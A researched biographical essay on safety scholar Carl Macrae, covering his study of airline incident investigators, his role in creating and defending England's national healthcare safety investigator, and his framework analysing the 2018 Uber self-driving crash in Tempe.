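# Carl Macrae: from airline safety to the safety of AI in healthcare

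## Training and the study of airline safety investigators, to 2014

Carl Macrae is a British applied psychologist who studies how organisations learn from failures and near misses. He learned the subject among airline safety investigators, helped bring about a national safety investigator for England's health service, and since 2018 has worked on failures of autonomous systems and of AI in healthcare. His work is relevant to AI safety because people who build and use AI need to learn from failures, preferably while the failures are still small, and airlines have worked on this problem for decades.

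### Education and first papers

Macrae took a bachelor's degree at the University of Manchester and a doctorate at the University of East Anglia, according to TEQSA's *Professor Carl Macrae*, a conference profile from Australia's higher-education regulator. The profile also lists a postdoctoral fellowship from the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), which funds social science in Britain, and research posts at the London School of Economics, Imperial College London, Oxford and Leicester. Neither the profile nor his early papers give the years of the degrees or the fellowship, but the papers show that he was doing his doctoral research at East Anglia in 2002 and had finished it and moved to the London School of Economics by May 2007. By 2014 he held a fellowship at Imperial from the Health Foundation, a British health charity.

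Macrae's doctorate examined how airline investigators assess risk from reports of minor incidents. In *Analyzing Near-Miss Events*, Macrae (2007) names Nick Pidgeon and Mike O'Leary as his supervisors, and the ESRC and an industry partner as his funders. Pidgeon, an academic at East Anglia, studied the causes of disasters. O'Leary worked in the safety department of British Airways, where the research began.

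*Workshop on the Investigation and Reporting of Incidents and Accidents* (Johnson, 2002) includes two papers that the three wrote together. O'Leary led the first, on the airline's safety databases. It compares how well pilots in computerised "glass" cockpits and pilots of older aircraft kept track of what was going on. Analysts had gone through about 3,700 confidential reports and marked signs of good or bad awareness of the aircraft's surroundings, its flight settings and its systems. In the older fleets 79% of the marks were positive, against 60% in the glass fleets. This is weak evidence about flying in general, because pilots nearly always filled in the questionnaires after something had gone wrong, only about a hundred of the 396 marks came from the older fleets, and most of those fleets carried a flight engineer as well as the pilots. But the comparison did not support the hope that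 new technology alone would make crews more aware.

Macrae led the second paper, on how British Airways graded incidents. Investigators placed each report on a three-by-three grid of severity and probability of recurrence, which gave a grade from A (severe) to E (minimal). High severity with a low probability of recurrence gave a C, as did low severity with a high probability. An event that nearly destroyed an aircraft but seemed unlikely to recur could therefore get the same grade as a minor one that happened every week. Macrae and his co-authors thought the grid was helpful for routine events but much less so for the rare, complex combinations of failures behind major accidents, because nobody knows how often those occur. Macrae pursued this doubt in his later research.

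### A landing in the rain

*Interrogating the Unknown* (Macrae, 2007) describes an incident that illustrates the vocabulary of all his later work. A crew landing in rain used nearly the full length of the runway, but nobody was harmed. Distracted by a suspected windscreen wiper failure, they had mistakenly left on the autothrottle, which controls engine power automatically.

This was a close call, or near miss, in which something went wrong but no serious harm followed. The airline's investigators learned of it through incident reporting, a system in which staff report errors, hazards and near misses for others to analyse. The investigator who read the report flagged it for closer examination, the first step in a safety investigation. In such an investigation, investigators try to find out why something failed so that they can prevent a repeat, and they leave aside questions of blame and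 liability.

Resilience, in Macrae's sense, is an organisation's capacity to notice, contain and recover from disruptions before they become accidents. The crew did recover, but with hardly any runway left, and the investigator was more troubled by that than reassured by the harmless outcome. The risk was also sociotechnical, meaning that it arose from the interaction of technology with people, organisations and culture. The wiper, the automatic throttle, the wet tarmac and the crew's attention might each have seemed tolerable alone, so an engineer who checked only the wiper would have missed the problem.

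### The argument of *Close Calls*

*Close Calls* (2014), the book that grew out of the doctorate, is about the people who have to decide whether a brief report of a minor incident matters. It opens at Heathrow on 21 November 1989, when a Boeing 747 came out of thick cloud seconds before touchdown, far off the line of the runway, and climbed away over a hotel with little more than twelve feet to spare. Macrae uses the story mostly as a contrast with ordinary reports, because the danger in such an approach is obvious and such approaches hardly ever happen. The ordinary report is a line or two about, say, a wrong departure route that a crew entered in the flight computer and corrected after take-off.

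Over four years Macrae studied 26 investigators in five airlines and two national air safety agencies. Five of these organisations were in Britain and two in Australia. He held 39 interviews, watched investigators at work for about 400 hours, and discussed 464 incident reports with them as they made their assessments. In one early round he had them think aloud over a set of ten reports. He also took his findings back to them for comment as he went. This makes it likely that they recognised themselves in the result, but it does not show that their methods worked. The coverage was uneven. According to Macrae's table of participants, ten of the 26 worked at one large airline, where he also spent his three months of observation. The two small airlines and the medium-sized one supplied a single investigator each.

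The argument starts from what investigators count as safe. Under risk management guidelines, they were supposed to estimate how likely and how severe a future harm would be, but they had little faith in this. Almost any error on an airliner could, in some combination of events, lead to a crash, so a worst-case estimate would rate every report as catastrophic, while an honest estimate of probability would usually be tiny. Instead they asked, as one of them put it to Macrae, "What are the things that stop this being a catastrophe?"

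The ground proximity warning, which sounds when an aircraft is heading for terrain and the crew must pull up, shows the difference. Investigators regarded a real warning as about as bad as things get, even if the crew climbed away, because no further defence remained. Judged by outcome, the system would have worked. Investigators also did not consider the alarm a defence in its own right, because it protects nobody unless the crew have the training and procedures to act on it. Macrae (2014) contrasts this view with the usual definition of safety as the absence of harm in *Understanding and Interpreting Safety*, the book's third chapter.

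Investigators looked at ordinary qualities of the work, such as whether people had the skills and tools for the task, understood the situation, talked to each other and could check each other's work. They also looked at whether the procedures were suitable and whether any margin remained. One crew attempted take-off at too low a speed because a marker on the airspeed dial was in the wrong place. The other pilot had missed the error because the dial is hard to read from the right-hand seat. Another crew had enough fuel to circle for forty minutes before landing, but they had to wait forty-two minutes, a snowstorm arrived, and they landed on part of their emergency reserve. In both cases the investigators were concerned about the weakness in the check or the margin, regardless of how the flight ended.

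Before they can judge a weakness, investigators have to notice it, and this is the most original part of Macrae's account. They assume that what they know about their own airline is incomplete and partly out of date. A quiet week worries them, because it probably means that they are not hearing about problems. So they search the reports for grounds to doubt what they thought they knew, and Macrae describes four ways in which they find them:

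- They connect the event with a past accident. The investigator who read about the wet runway called it "a bit of a QF1", after a flight that had overrun a runway in heavy rain, partly because of a distracted crew.
- They make a pattern out of several events. About three reports of loose cargo in one month and seven in the next turned out to come from the same terminal.
- They sense that something does not fit. After an engine warning, engineering control had told a crew to run the engine twice and, if all was clear, to leave. An investigator thought that there should have been more checks, made some telephone calls, and found that the engine specialists were unhappy too.
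- They come across something new. Flight controls that stuck briefly at cruising height led to the discovery that de-icing fluid was drying in crevices, taking up moisture on humid days and then freezing.

The investigators made these judgments without statistics, and could call two events a trend and three or four a spate. Macrae defends the practice by arguing, correctly, that a risk in its early stages produces too few events for statistical analysis. But people who look for patterns in two or three events will also find patterns that are not there. His two 2007 papers explain how investigators become suspicious, but neither counts the suspicions that came to nothing, so how often investigators' suspicions are justified remains unknown.

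Airline safety units have no executive authority, so investigators who suspect a problem cannot order anyone to act on it. Macrae (2014), in *Improving and Evaluating Safety*, explains that oversight is kept separate from operations to encourage people to report. Instead of giving orders, investigators ask an engineer to check a part, a manager to talk to a crew, or a specialist to review a procedure. The people who take up these requests form a temporary network around the problem, which may include outside contractors and the aircraft's manufacturer. Regular briefings and board papers inform directors of the more serious events. They also record who knew about a risk and who was responsible for dealing with it, and this record gives investigators most of their influence.

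Much of the oversight then consists of deciding when to intervene. Macrae found that investigators weighed how much the airline could learn, whether somebody was already dealing with the matter, and whether anything practical was left to do. At one foreign airport, ground staff repeatedly directed aircraft too close to a building, and once an engine hit a concrete pillar. Investigators at first left this to the local managers, who seemed to have an adequate plan, but stepped in when the reports continued. In another case, a pilot's seat lurched forward during landing. The investigators waited because engineers had already replaced the slightly worn rails and referred the fault to the manufacturer. This oversight depends on colleagues being willing to answer investigators, and Macrae warns that fear of blame can badly damage that willingness.

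### Weick, Reason and Turner

Macrae built the account on three older bodies of theory. One was the work of Karl Weick, an American organisational psychologist, on "sensemaking", which is how people work out what is happening when events confuse them. In most of that literature, sensemaking follows a surprise. Macrae added that investigators produce the surprise themselves by questioning something everybody else takes for granted.

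The British sociologist Barry Turner had argued in the 1970s that disasters incubate, sometimes for years, as events that contradict managers' beliefs accumulate and nobody revises those beliefs. Seen this way, Macrae's investigators deliberately revise beliefs in response to such events as part of their daily work, which the organisations in Turner's cases failed to do.

Macrae partly disagrees with James Reason, the psychologist who described accidents as failures that pass through weaknesses in several layers of defence. Macrae accepts that defences need depth, and adds that investigators pay most attention to the layers an incident never reached. But he objects to picturing defences as castle walls that keep hazards out. The investigators saw defences as keeping the airline's own operations within limits that people understood and could control. The disagreement is small, because Macrae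 supports this point by citing a later book by Reason and a co-author, and Reason had always counted rules and procedures among the defences.

### Reception, and how far the findings travel

Downer (2017), in *Book Review*, praised the book warmly. John Downer, a sociologist of risk at the University of Bristol, admired Macrae's sophisticated account of how hard it is to learn from accidents that never happened, and thought many of the lessons useful in places such as operating theatres and reactor control rooms. He counted it in the book's favour that it offers few easy answers, and he raised no real objection. He described the fieldwork as covering five large airlines, though only two were large, and he defined close calls as accidents that people avoid by chance more than by design. That definition fits the 747 over the hotel but not most of the reports in the study, where somebody caught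 the error much as the airline intended. Downer was not a complete outsider either, since Downer and Power (2010), in *Special Issue on Close Calls, Near Misses and Early Warnings*, had published an article by Macrae on how near misses come to count as such.

The publisher's page for Macrae's *Close Calls* promotes the book with high praise from Weick, Reason, the American healthcare reformer Don Berwick and the Australian safety scholar Andrew Hopkins. The book builds on the theories of two of the four. According to TEQSA, the British Psychological Society shortlisted the book for its 2017 awards.

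Macrae did not claim that investigators lived up to the vigilance he described, and he said that whether his findings applied to other industries was an empirical question. He expected them to apply to some extent, because reporting systems have much the same structure everywhere and the people who run them probably face similar difficulties.

There are also reasons to expect trouble. Airlines oblige their staff to report. The investigators at the main airline had long experience as pilots, engineers or cabin crew, followed by two to twenty years in safety oversight, and they knew the past accidents on which the method relies. Aviation's safety record is also due to design, manufacture and regulation, as *Close Calls* acknowledges, and because the study did not measure accidents, it cannot show how much the investigators add. Macrae had a supervisor inside British Airways and money from an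 industry partner, which must have helped him get access and may be one reason why his account of the investigators is so positive.

An organisation that installed the database and the risk grid without hiring people of this kind would have copied the part of the system that the investigators trusted least. In 2007, Macrae warned that efforts to standardise risk management could easily lose the detailed practical knowledge that made it work.

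## A national safety investigator for England's health service, 2013 to 2026

By the early 2010s, staff in England's National Health Service (NHS) were filing enormous numbers of incident reports to a database, but no permanent body investigated failures whose causes spanned hospitals, regulators, suppliers and government. Between 2013 and 2026, Macrae called for such a body, helped to design it, worked for it, studied it and argued against abolishing it.

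### The case for a permanent investigator

Macrae, who already held a Health Foundation fellowship at Imperial College London, set out the case in a blog for the foundation in early 2013. A public inquiry led by Robert Francis was about to report on Stafford Hospital, part of the Mid Staffordshire trust, where patients had suffered appalling failures of care. A few weeks earlier, airlines had grounded every Boeing 787 in the world after a battery caught fire on one parked aircraft and another made an emergency landing, although nobody was hurt.

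The standing arrangements behind the grounding mattered more to Macrae than its speed. Independent investigators, who take no part in running or regulating the industry, examine every aviation accident and serious incident. They can trace the causes to the manufacturer or the regulator, and they publish their findings. In the NHS, hospitals, regulators and the bodies that pay for care carried out thousands of investigations a year, but none of them had a mandate to look at the whole system, and some might unwittingly be a source of the risk. For the largest failures, the NHS waited for public inquiries, which were rare and slow. The Francis inquiry took two and a half years.

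Macrae has used this argument for independence ever since. A regulator that investigates harm to patients may have to investigate its own inspections, and nobody should rely on it to do that well. The comparison with the 787 is weaker, because a burning battery is a single fault that the manufacturer can fix, whereas the failures at Stafford built up over years and involved many people. An independent investigator might have explained those failures sooner, but others would still have had to fix them.

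Macrae and Charles Vincent, an Oxford psychologist who had helped write a protocol for analysing clinical incidents in 2000, turned the idea into a formal proposal in *Learning from failure* (2014). They called for an independent body of experts to investigate safety problems across the whole health service and recommend practical improvements. Macrae said in a press release, published by Medical Xpress as *Independent safety investigation needed in the NHS* (2014), that no existing form of NHS investigation had the remit, capacity or authority to do this routinely.

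### Filing cabinets

By August 2015 Macrae had moved to Vincent's department at Oxford, where he published his most pointed healthcare paper, *The problem with incident reporting* (2015, in print 2016). He argued that when hospitals borrowed incident reporting from airlines, they copied the forms and databases but left out most of the questioning that follows a report in an airline. He wrote that healthcare had reproduced the filing cabinets, a reference to a government report of 2000 that described 47 four-drawer cabinets of old investigations at British Airways, most of them of only historic value.

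The national reporting system held 1.7 million incidents, about a fifth of them falls. Macrae thought hospitals could count common falls better by other means. Managers took a rising total as the sign of a good safety culture, and charted the totals to measure safety. Macrae objected that reports capture only a tiny fraction of harmful events, and that when reports of a problem decline, staff may have solved it or simply got used to it.

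He was just as sceptical of attempts to make the reports more accurate. In his view, a patient receiving another patient's medicine is enough to justify an investigation, and a longer form will mostly collect details that turn out to be wrong. He worried less about bias than statisticians do, because publicity about a problem leads people to notice and report more of it, which is what an investigator wants. He also objected to the common practice of reporting to one's line manager, who may filter out bad news or punish the person who brings it. Airlines reduce this danger by keeping safety oversight separate from operations.

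Most of this is persuasive, but no health service could investigate 1.7 million reports the way airline investigators worked through theirs in *Close Calls*. Macrae proposed asking for fewer and more specific reports, for instance of missing equipment or poor staffing, and keeping a general category for everything else. That would reduce the volume, but by his own reasoning it would also be risky, because the investigators he admired often found trouble in reports that looked trivial.

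### From the select committee to HSIB

Macrae took part in every stage of what followed, as he declared in *Investigating for improvement?*, a 2019 paper. He was specialist adviser to the Commons Public Administration Select Committee during its inquiry into how the NHS investigated clinical incidents. In 2015 the committee recommended a permanent, independent national investigator. The government agreed and expected to have one in place by April 2016.

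An Expert Advisory Group then worked out the design. Its members included patient representatives, senior clinicians, academics, air accident investigators and people who had investigated failures in maternity care at Morecambe Bay, according to *From safety science to operational reality* (Peerally, Sutton and colleagues, 2026). Macrae sat on this group and later advised the team that set up the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB). HSIB started work in April 2017, a year later than planned. Macrae joined it part-time as associate director of research and evaluation, a post also called researcher-in-residence. He still held the post in July 2018, when he was also a senior associate at Nottingham University Business School. By March 2019 he had left HSIB and was a professor at Nottingham.

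The biographical note to *Healthcare safety investigations must offer a safe space for learning* (2018), an opinion piece by Macrae, credits his research with having "helped lead to" HSIB. The dates fit, since his proposal with Vincent appeared on 31 October 2014 and the committee reported the following year. But others were also pressing for change. The Health Foundation's *Reporting and investigations* (2014), a blog post published four days after the proposal, pointed to the long campaign of James Titcombe, whose family's case showed how failed investigations hurt people. The government announced its decision in a document that also responded to the Morecambe Bay investigation and a consultation on whistleblowing. *Independent investigation needed into hospital failures*, an article on the Australian medical news site InSight+, attributes HSIB to several major reviews of how the NHS had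 handled incidents.

"Helped lead to" therefore seems fair, while "led to" would be an overstatement. The scandals made ministers want a remedy, and Macrae and Vincent had one ready. Macrae then worked with the people who put it into practice, so he has never been a detached judge of the result.

HSIB opened as part of NHS Improvement, a regulator, without the independence Macrae wanted. In March 2017, he and Vincent called for an act of Parliament to separate HSIB from the regulator (Medical Xpress, 2017). Macrae told SHP, a trade magazine for safety professionals, that investigators should not routinely hand witness statements or their own notes to regulators or courts. In *Investigating for improvement*, Macrae and Vincent (2017) set out principles for any country that wanted a national investigator.

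This protection for witnesses became known as the "safe space", and some feared it would keep the truth from bereaved families or make it harder for them to sue. Macrae replied in 2018 that the police and regulators would keep all their powers to gather their own evidence, hospitals would still have a legal duty to be candid with families, and HSIB would publish a full report. Only the raw evidence would stay with the investigators. He pointed out that just 45% of NHS staff thought their organisation treated people fairly after an incident. He also cited the case of the American aviation regulator, which had promised not to prosecute pilots over information they gave about certain altitude errors. Reporting collapsed when the regulator withdrew that promise in 1972.

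The American case is good evidence that people stop talking when they fear punishment. It does not show that care becomes safer when they talk, and *Duties of Candour in Healthcare*, a legal article, emphasises this gap in the evidence. Macrae described national investigation as an experiment at an early stage. The promise of confidentiality also disadvantages families, because a family that wants to know exactly what a surgeon told the investigators will not find out. The best defence of the promise is that the surgeon might otherwise have told them nothing. Macrae wanted the law to go further and oblige people to take part in HSIB's investigations, as other industries do.

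### Patients are not aeroplanes

Many clinicians were tired of hearing about airlines. Macrae and Kevin Stewart, HSIB's medical director, accepted most of this complaint in *Can we import improvements from industry to healthcare?* (2019). They wrote that patients are not aeroplanes, and that healthcare is better understood as perhaps twenty industries than as one. But aviation is more varied than its admirers in hospitals suppose, since it also depends on engineers, maintenance technicians and designers. A maintenance engineer who works alone, diagnoses obscure faults and hands jobs over to the next shift may have more to teach a family doctor than a pilot has.

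They mainly argued that hospitals tend to import a tool without what made it work. Airline crews train together at length in standard ways of communicating before they use checklists, while hospitals often expect the checklist itself to create the team. To decide whether an aircraft with a broken part may fly, airlines also consult a list that can exceed 400 pages and specifies which other parts must be working and what the crew must avoid. In surgery, about a fifth of operations start with some equipment missing.

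Hospital investigators also have less evidence. There is no flight recorder, few procedures are standard enough to show where somebody departed from them, and often only the patient and family have seen the whole course of treatment. Health services also have no equivalent of Boeing or Airbus, which design the aircraft, coordinate the suppliers and specify the maintenance, down to forbidding one engineer to do the same job on both engines of certain aircraft. An air accident investigator can therefore send recommendations to the manufacturer. Macrae and Stewart mention this difference, but it seems to matter more than they allow.

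Macrae's 2019 paper on national investigators, written as Norway was opening its own, recommends five strategies:

- They should investigate risks that arise from many organisations together and that no single one can solve, such as poor workforce planning or badly integrated equipment. They also need clear criteria for choosing among them, or the number of problems will overwhelm them.
- Their recommendations should rebuild parts of the safety system and bring together the organisations needed to do it. Each set of recommendations should include an independent evaluation.
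- They should develop and test their methods in public.
- Their reports should give weight to what patients, families and front-line staff know, including where real work departs from official policy.
- They should publicise the risks they find and keep a public record of each recommendation and the response to it.

### What the investigators achieved

HSIB's early methods were poor. For *How can specialist investigation agencies inform system-wide learning for patient safety?* (2024), Crompton, Waring and colleagues interviewed 33 people between 2019 and 2021, 19 of them HSIB staff. Macrae was a co-author, as was Rosie Benneyworth, chief executive of HSIB's successor, so the article's criticisms deserve more trust than its praise. Staff had no agreed way of investigating, and some said that conclusions about the wider system rested on hunches. For a time, managers gave each new case to the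 next investigator in the queue, regardless of expertise. Staff from the health service clashed with colleagues from transport and the military, who knew more about investigation and less about hospitals. Interviewees from outside HSIB valued the safe space, but several doubted that a body without power over anyone could get its recommendations carried out.

HSIB's managers replaced the queue and began to standardise the methods, and a critical 2022 review of its leadership and culture prompted further changes. Crompton and colleagues, who include Macrae, also concede that HSIB's founders perhaps should have looked less to other industries and more to earlier inspection and inquiry bodies within healthcare.

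In October 2023 the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) replaced HSIB. The new body had the legal independence that Macrae and Vincent had asked for. It has since investigated subjects including temporary staffing and AI scribes, which draft medical records from recorded conversations.

Peerally and colleagues studied 22 HSIB reports from 2021 and 2022, although their breakdown of recommendations covers only eleven of them. They graded 39 recommendations on an American scale that rates a measure as stronger the less it depends on people continuing to comply. New policies and training count as weak, and redesigned equipment counts as strong. They rated 36 recommendations as weak, three as intermediate and none as strong. The weak ones included all three recommendations about dentists extracting the wrong tooth and all five about oxygen during the Covid-19 pandemic.

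This falls well short of Macrae's second strategy. A national policy can still lead to stronger measures in hospitals, and the researchers did not follow the recommendations that far. Judging by their interviews, though, this seems unlikely to happen often. Senior people at the receiving organisations said they were drowning in recommendations, HSSIB gave them no costs or business case, and it consulted them late. One said some recommendations ended up in the bin. Investigators admitted to softening proposals that recipients called unachievable, and one spent half the time working out whom to speak to in the large national bodies.

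HSSIB's own account is more positive. In the Health and Social Care Committee's *The work of NHS England* (2026), the transcript of a Commons hearing, Benneyworth said that HSSIB had made 37 recommendations by the end of March 2026, and that one, on tears in the body's main artery, was saving 300 lives a year. If that is right, that recommendation alone would justify a staff of about 50. But it is only one recommendation, and Benneyworth did not explain where the figure came from. Jeremy Hunt, who set up HSIB as health secretary, called the results mixed. He thought that the safe space now worked well, that some early reports had been vague, and that the main failure was that hospitals seldom acted on investigators' recommendations.

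### The attempt to move HSSIB into the CQC

In July 2025 Penny Dash, now chair of NHS England, published a review of patient safety for the government. She found too many organisations with overlapping duties, and too many recommendations that changed nothing. She proposed moving HSSIB's work into the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects health and care providers in England. The government agreed and put the transfer into its Health Bill. In *Health Bill* (2026), a fact sheet from May, the Department of Health and Social Care argued that hospitals would take more notice of recommendations from their regulator, and that inspectors and investigators would learn from one another. The law would still forbid investigators from passing protected evidence to the rest of the CQC, and the transfer would happen only after the CQC, itself in difficulty, had improved.

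Macrae gave evidence against the plan to the Commons Health and Social Care Committee on 20 May 2026. He appeared as a professor at Nottingham and a research professor at Cambridge's Healthcare Improvement Studies Institute, known as THIS Institute. He told MPs that HSSIB investigates the whole system, including the CQC. He said that after the merger, one part of the CQC would be investigating another while the two contested access to the evidence. After the Shoreham air crash of 2015, he recalled, the police asked the High Court for material held by the accident investigators. By his account, the court refused because disclosure would discourage people from speaking to investigators in future. He also objected that a board led by the heads of the bodies under investigation would direct the investigators' work.

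Hunt agreed about the danger and gave the example of a midwife who would have to admit to breaking a regulation. Even if the law protected what she told investigators, she might not trust that protection, and might say nothing for fear that the regulator would close her unit. Benneyworth thought a separate board and identity within the CQC might reduce the problem. Macrae found it very hard to imagine any wording that would solve it.

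Dash held to her proposal. She told the committee that local teams already carried out some 3,000 investigations a year, and that HSSIB was spending its time on problems such as corridor care, the treatment of patients in hospital corridors, which everyone knew was bad and many people were already trying to fix. Her idea of a safety problem was something specific, like a faulty bolt or a badly labelled drug, whereas Macrae had wanted a national investigator for problems with many causes and no single owner. Dash still had a point, because under his own first strategy, investigators should concentrate on what nobody else can tackle. Both sides cited the same 2019 study, co-written by Macrae, which counted more than 120 organisations with some regulatory influence over NHS providers.

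The CQC told the committee in writing that it had yet to find a workable way to remove the conflict of interest, as Healthcare Management's *CQC warns HSSIB merger risks 'conflict of interest'* reported. Patient Safety Learning, a charity, highlighted a possibility in the same evidence, that the CQC's regulators might ask a court to admit an investigation report while its investigators opposed the request. Dash said the CQC had favoured the merger at the time of her review.

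When MPs examined the transfer clause in July, one amendment, recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 59*, would have created a committee inside the CQC to oversee the investigators. That might have eased Benneyworth's worry about a shared board, but it would not have resolved Macrae's objection, because the CQC would still have been investigating itself.

In October 2026, while the Bill was in the House of Lords, the government dropped the plan. Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026) lists Macrae among the critics, along with the MP Bernard Jenkin, who had chaired the 2015 select committee inquiry, and the all-party parliamentary group on patient safety, which Hunt chairs. Several of these critics had helped create the investigator. The CQC's doubts probably influenced ministers more, because it would have been difficult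 to transfer the work to an organisation that did not know how to take it on.

Since 22 October 2026 the Department of Health and Social Care's stated position has been that the Bill will preserve HSSIB's current legal status. The Bill still had to pass the Lords, and the Health Foundation's *Briefing* (2026) of 26 October addressed its committee stage there. Hunt had also asked for a legal duty on the National Quality Board, which coordinates quality across the NHS, to decide within six months whether the NHS would carry out each recommendation from a public inquiry, and if so who would do it and by when.

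## The Uber crash and a framework for failures of autonomous systems, 2018 to 2022

After leaving HSIB, Macrae began studying machines that do part of the work of drivers and doctors. He became professor of organisational behaviour and psychology at Nottingham University Business School, and by April 2019 he was publishing on AI there, starting with its use in hospitals in *Governing the safety of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Macrae, 2019). TEQSA also lists him as a visiting professor in human factors and digital safety at Halmstad University in Sweden. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds health research, paid for at least part of the new research through a grant that, judging by its number, was probably awarded in 2018.

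Macrae uses the term "autonomous and intelligent systems" (AIS) for technologies that reason or act towards a goal without real-time human input, such as self-driving cars, diagnostic software and trading algorithms. His main study of AIS is about a single self-driving car.

### Blade Runners and tin kickers

*From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers* (Macrae, 2021), a short essay, sets out the attitude behind that study by contrasting two ways of responding when an AI system goes wrong. In the film *Blade Runner*, professional hunters track down and destroy rogue humanoid machines. Macrae uses them to represent a style of governance that looks for one deviant part or person to punish, judges it against a fixed standard and works in secret. "Tin kickers" are air crash investigators, who pick through wreckage. Like the investigators in Macrae's earlier work, they look at the whole system and leave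 blame aside. They ask why odd behaviour made sense to people at the time, and they involve everyone concerned while keeping control of their own findings.

Macrae thought the first style was already common. Human operators were being blamed for failures of complex AI, and many ethical guidelines treated accountability as deciding afterwards who was responsible. Tin kickers were also investigating car crashes, but companies were slow to respond. Tesla had not acknowledged the recommendations that federal investigators made after a fatal crash in 2016. Uber had given itself up to five years to build a safety management system, a formal set of procedures for finding and controlling risks.

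The contrast is useful but too simple, because someone must also be able to take a dangerous machine off the road, and crash investigators cannot. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after its fatal crash, while the investigators' report took twenty months. Macrae's earlier case for HSIB's "safe space" left police and regulators their powers, but the essay gives those powers almost no role.

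### Six seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo under computer control struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with an experimental driving system, and one employee sat at the wheel to monitor it. No self-driving car had killed a pedestrian before. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, published a second-by-second record of the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019).

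| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for Herzberg | Prediction or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | about 45 | Vehicle and unknown object, by turns | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
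| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Emergency; one-second pause begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Pause ends; alarm sounds; gentle slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator takes the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, early enough for the car to stop. The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and the usual goal of objects of its kind. It would normally expect a vehicle, for example, to continue along its lane. But whenever the software changed an object's label, it discarded the object's past positions, so it treated Herzberg, who was walking steadily across the road, as a series of new objects with no history. It also assigned no goal to objects it labelled unknown, and so treated them as stationary. It never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, and even if it had, it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing, because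 she was outside a crosswalk.

Uber called the one-second pause "action suppression". It gave the software time to rule out a false alarm and the operator time to take over, but nothing alerted the operator when it began. During the pause, the Volvo slowed from 43.2 to 40.5 mph and travelled nearly 19 metres. It was going 39 mph at impact.

Removing the pause alone would probably not have saved Herzberg. Uber had also limited how hard the system could brake, and when the system could not avoid a collision within those limits, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently instead of braking hard to reduce the impact. The Volvo's own emergency braking system had no such rule, but Uber had switched it off during automated driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between their commands. In Volvo's simulations, its system began braking 1.4 seconds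 before impact, only a fifth of a second before Uber's software recognised the emergency. It avoided the collision in 17 of 20 simulations, each with different movements by Herzberg, and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but a British test with a real car and a dummy gave broadly similar results.

The operator was the last defence. A television show was streaming on her phone, and she looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. Uber had put two people in each test car until the autumn of 2017, but she was alone that night.

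In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, Macrae (2022) cites a police calculation that Herzberg needed to walk only another 2.1 feet (about 64 centimetres) to get clear. He remarks that the crash was nearly a close call. If she had got clear, the same weaknesses would have existed, and at most a brief incident report would have recorded them.

### Five domains and 24 patterns

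Macrae gathered 48 public documents about the crash: 18 from the NTSB, seven from Uber (including safety reviews it carried out or commissioned), and 23 press articles, many of which drew on people inside the company. He analysed them by constant comparison, a method from sociology in which the researcher labels each relevant fact, compares the labels with one another and with new documents, and merges them into broader concepts until these account for all the material. He then compared the result with older theories of accidents, including those of Turner and Reason. The resulting framework, SOTEC, groups 24 patterns of failure into five domains of sociotechnical risk: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural.

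Structural risk comes from the way parts of a system depend on one another. In a "failure cascade", one fault sets off the next. In the Uber crash, the changing labels left the software without a prediction of the pedestrian's path, so the car did not brake early. By the time the software recognised the danger, its rules excluded a hard stop. A "vigilance dependency" is a design that is safe only while a person keeps watching.

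The organisational domain covers how people arrange and supervise the work. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety management system and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also did that job, but had no experience in it. Macrae calls this a "governance gap" and calls the removal of the second operator "supervisory degradation".

Technological risk comes from what the equipment can and cannot do. Macrae calls the discarding of the pedestrian's past positions "hazard masking", because the design hid a moving person from the part of the software that predicted movement. He calls Uber's decision to rely on its experimental system, with Volvo's simpler automatic braking switched off, "autonomy reliance".

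Gaps in what people know about a system create epistemic risk. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber used motorised dummies to train them for it. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Yet the software did not assign such pedestrians the goal of crossing the road. This pattern, "insensitivity to experience", is one of the best supported of the 24 patterns, because the official record documents both what the operators knew and what the software lacked.

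Cultural risk arises from shared beliefs and values. One such belief, "presumptive reliability", is that a person can monitor a machine for hours without help. Uber had cameras facing its operators but seldom reviewed the recordings, although it had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in the few checks it made between April 2017 and February 2018. Another cultural pattern is "concern quashing". Staff who thought the cars were unsafe had no authority to stop the tests.

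The domains are not separate causes. The one-second pause, for example, appears in three of them, under four different names. Macrae accepts that the patterns overlap and describes the domains as lenses. Because of the overlap, nobody can judge how dangerous a company is by counting its patterns, and another analyst might well sort the same facts differently. Macrae is the paper's only author, and he describes no check by a second coder.

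### How Uber lost its second operator

The framework is more useful for showing how a weakness in one domain leads to a weakness in another. In 2016, Uber's then chief executive had said that the company would be finished if it was not among the first with self-driving cars. Macrae calls this "existential pressure". Developers were then publicising how many miles their cars drove themselves, and according to press reports, Uber's managers concentrated on raising that number, although it had little to do with whether the software was improving ("performative production"). Putting one operator in each car instead of two let the same staff drive more miles. The remaining operator had to watch the road, monitor the system and log unusual events, with nobody beside her to object if she used her phone. Uber also had no safety specialist to point out how badly people perform such tasks.

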